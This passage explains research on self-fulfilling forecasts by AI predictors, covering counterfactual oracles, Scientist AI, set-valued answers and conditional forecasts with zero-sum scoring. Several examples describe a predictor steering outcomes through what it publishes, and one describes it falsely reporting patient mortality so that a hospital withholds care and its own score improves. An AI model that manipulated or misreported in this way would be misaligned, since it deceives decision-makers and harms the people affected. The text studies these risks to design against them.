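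Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation shows the same gap. They trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of its normal level plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company with a normal profit of 6, the trained network forecasts 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5. More training can't close this gap, because the network learns only from hidden cases.

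The hidden cases also have to be realistic. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors still test the treatment when the system hides the forecast.

Rubi and Johannes point out that people who don't get an answer will probably ask again, perhaps in different words. If they then read an answer, the case includes the influence that hiding the first answer was supposed to exclude. If this happened in half of the hidden cases, and the second answer was the same as the first, the forecast for the company with a normal profit of 6 would settle at about 7.3. If it happened every time, the forecast would settle at 10.5, and the design would be equivalent to ordinary retraining.

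A second oracle causes the same problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each train a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle learns from cases where nobody saw its own forecast but people could see the other's. So it learns to predict how people react to the other's forecast, and the two oracles stop adjusting only when they reach a self-consistent forecast. To prevent this, the companies would have to hide both forecasts at the same time, which competitors might not agree to.

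*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides the answer only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Users always get an answer, but there are no real outcomes against which to check the oracle's prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer.

Heitzig objects that all such forecasts describe the wrong world. They assume that nobody reads the answer, but the person asking already knows that she will read it. How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes, people who ask about future risks want forecasts that will turn out false because someone acts on them. A hidden forecast is also nearly right when publishing it would change little. But the objection holds for a founder deciding whether to leave her job, who needs to know her chance after the investors have read the forecast.

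### A fixed stand-in for the predictor

Rubi and Johannes suggest having the oracle assume that people will read a forecast from a simpler predictor instead of its own. They prefer this to having the oracle imagine a world without itself, because people in that world would want to build another oracle. If the oracle imagined that no oracle could ever exist, its forecasts might still be useful for some technical research but would be a poor guide to AI policy.

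The oracle then gives a single answer, at depth 1 with the stand-in's forecast as the anchor, but that answer predicts how people would respond to the stand-in's forecast rather than to the oracle's own. If the startup oracle's stand-in always says 50%, the oracle says 42%, which leads to an actual chance of about 32%. The oracle's forecast is nearly correct if the stand-in's forecast is nearly self-consistent.

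Someone has to choose the stand-in, and that choice can decide what happens. The startup oracle announces 10% if the stand-in gives 10%, and 90% if it gives 90%, and either forecast comes true. Rubi and Johannes warn that letting the oracle influence the choice would be risky, though they think it could be quite easy for people to specify a particular stand-in.

The designers would also have to leave the stand-in unchanged. If they replaced it with the latest oracle at every release, the forecasts would move one step per release, as in ordinary retraining.

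### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, proposes a design called Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting. The design aims for a system with a great deal of intelligence but little in the way of goals or means of acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, which separates the predictor from a "scaffold", ordinary code that decides what to publish.

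The predictor is trained on a fixed dataset to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its prior beliefs and those data. The dataset records most text as a claim someone made, not as a fact. This is meant to teach the predictor to explain why people say things instead of imitating them.

The predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention, an outside act that sets the forecast to a given value. It considers only how publishing 90% would affect what happens next, and does not take the 90% as evidence that the startup was already strong. It can therefore estimate the chance of success for any forecast that the scaffold might publish.

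These estimates amount to the reaction function, T. The predictor applies T once per question, and the scaffold searches for a forecast p where T(p) = p, so the whole system aims for an equilibrium instead of stopping at a fixed depth. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor about such reactions partly by creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

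One design bars any signal about the consequences of publishing a forecast from influencing training. This is stricter than a stop-gradient because it also bars developers from choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how well their forecasts did after release. Outcomes can still enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary observations, so the loop between versions remains, though records of past forecasts and their outcomes could help the next version learn the reaction function.

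When several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses among them by written rules. One permitted rule is to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm. In the bank example, where the self-consistent forecasts were 10%, 60% and 90%, this rule selects 10%. The scaffold's choice still determines whether a run is likely, but people can audit the rules it follows. When no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish one that is nearly self-consistent. It can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

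Bengio and colleagues use a moving counter to illustrate the steering they want to prevent. In each round the counter moves one step left or right, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is therefore correct, so a predictor could keep the counter near 10 without losing accuracy by announcing 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above 10.

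Their formal condition requires training to treat certain equally likely futures alike, including mirror images such as these. A predictor with the same symmetry couldn't favour 10, because it would have to pull the counter equally towards −10. It could still hold the counter at zero, which is its own mirror image. The condition applies to the training process, not the finished predictor, whose errors might break the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

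They also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers:

- the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training loss
- the most that training could multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training does not reward. Neither number can be calculated in practice, so the safety case depends on that argument. The safety case also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and interactions between several such predictors, which brought recursion back among counterfactual oracles.

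### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events and tries only to remove the predictor's choice of what to report. The predictor reports a set of probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set.

Requiring only that the outcome fall inside the published set would still leave the oracle a choice. In the startup example, 10% alone, 90% alone and the whole range from 0 to 100% would all pass this test. Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down or ignore it. Someone who reads "10% to 40%" might act as if the answer were 15%, or 20% to 30%, or might disregard it. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the outcomes that such readings would produce.

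Several sets may meet this condition, but one of them, the least fixed point, lies inside all the others. To build it, the oracle starts with the outcome when it gives no answer. It then adds the outcomes of announcing any selection of the values found so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the process never ends, the set also includes the values that the process approaches. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, because enlarging a set adds ways of reading it and removes none. Unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's proof, this argument doesn't require a continuous reaction function.

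The answer is simplest when the oracle has to report an interval. Heitzig's theorem has two conditions:

- The outcome changes continuously with a single announced number, and never falls when that number rises.
- Announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that the single numbers in it would produce.

The interval then runs from the no-answer outcome to the self-consistent forecast that repeated steps from that outcome would reach. When the no-answer outcome is the anchor, the interval contains the forecast at every depth.

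The table applies the method to earlier examples, using invented outcomes for the case where the predictor gives no answer. The theorem covers only the lending example, because in the others the reaction pushes the outcome away from the forecast. The same procedure still gives an interval for each of those if the second condition holds.

| Example | No-answer outcome | Self-consistent forecast | Interval |
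|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults, β = 0.4 | 8% | 10% | 8% to 10% |
| Crop price, β = −0.5 | 50 | 40 | 35 to 50 |
| Crop price, β = −1.5 | 44 | 40 | 0 to 100 |
| Side road | 25 minutes | none | 15 to 40 minutes |

The lending interval is narrow enough to be useful. With the steeper crop-price reaction, the interval grows until it covers every permitted price, so it is true but gives farmers no information. No single forecast for the side road can come true. The side road's interval is valid, but it includes the journey times for both an empty road and a full one.

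For the startup, Heitzig assumes that people react to the middle of the announced range, and that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the outcome towards 40%. The smallest set then contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values such as 27%, 31% and 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, because steps starting from 40% never cross the tipping point. An "even-handed" version starts from the no-answer outcome and all three self-consistent forecasts, and gives the full range from 10% to 90%. But a founder who receives that answer has a chance of about 41%, almost the same as with no answer.

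The startup example breaks the theorem's second condition. For instance, announcing 96% to 100% leads to a chance of about 93.2%, while single numbers in that range lead to between 93.8% and 95%. Heitzig attributes the gaps in the smallest set to this overshoot, but the whole set lies between 10% and 40%, where no range overshoots. The gaps appear because the oracle is allowed to report separate values without including those between them. Heitzig's appendix shows that such gaps can appear even when both conditions hold. If the oracle had to report an interval, it would answer 10% to 40%.

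One objection is that designers still choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. Heitzig replies that they choose before anyone asks a question, so the oracle has nothing to choose. A more serious weakness is that the answer depends on the no-answer outcome. Under the theorem's conditions, a no-answer chance of 79% would give an interval of 10% to 79%, while a chance of 81% would give 81% to 90%. An outsider who shifted the oracle's estimate of that chance by two points could therefore switch the answer from one interval to the other.

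Readers may also need a single number. A lender must charge each borrower one interest rate, so it would have to pick a score from the interval. The default rate would then stay within the interval but might not match that score. Heitzig suggests the least fixed point as a rule for the scaffold in Bengio and colleagues' design, but notes that the scaffold publishes one forecast rather than a set.

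### Forecasts for each possible decision

When a forecast affects events only through a decision, a predictor can forecast the outcome of each option. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that, under this condition, this conditional forecast has exactly one correct answer.

In their example, officials order social distancing if the forecast is that Covid cases will probably be high, and distancing then keeps cases low. No single forecast can be right, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do. Once the decision is given, the reaction function is flat, so the answer is the same at every depth from 1 upwards.

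This is the best available reply to Heitzig's objection, although Boeken and colleagues don't present it as one. After reading the forecast, the officials can still take either decision, so either half of it could describe the world they will be in, and they don't have to imagine that they never read it.

The predictor may still gain by influencing the decision. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If a predictor reports both figures honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.16. If it claims that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the expected error falls to 0.09, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance.

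Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. For each option, the hospital relies on the most favourable forecast it receives. If two predictors both give the dishonest forecast for extra care, they tie. But if one of them switches to the honest 20%, the hospital still gives the care, and that predictor wins with an expected error of 0.16 against 0.72. A predictor no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps both predictors equally.

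Hudson proves that if the predictors have the same information, the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, and all the forecasts for that option are honest. Among scoring rules that don't favour particular outcomes, only this kind of zero-sum scoring guarantees that result. The incentive to be honest about rejected options is weaker, but the decision-maker can strengthen it by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable options.

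In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks in a way that rewarded them for influencing the decision. With ordinary scoring, their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate. But accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum scoring prevented this. It also removed manipulation a network had already learned, and one version did so faster than training that ignored the network's influence on the decision.

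The options have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the predictor can still influence what the diner orders. Hudson shows that even a very long list of options can be searched efficiently, but many public forecasts have no such list. In a bank run, for example, thousands of depositors decide separately, and no single person can choose the outcome.

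Boeken and colleagues also propose replacing squared error with an unbiased estimate of the squared gap between the forecast and the outcomes it produces. Squared error rewards steering because part of it depends only on how predictable the event is. Suppose a lender gives two similar borrowers the score p and records their independent outcomes as y and z, each 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. The product (p − y)(p − z) equals (p − T(p))² on average, so a predictor trained to minimise it gains nothing by steering. However, all self-consistent forecasts would tie, so something else would still have to decide between 10% and 90% in the startup example. The method also needs two comparable outcomes for each forecast, which someone forecasting a single election can't collect.
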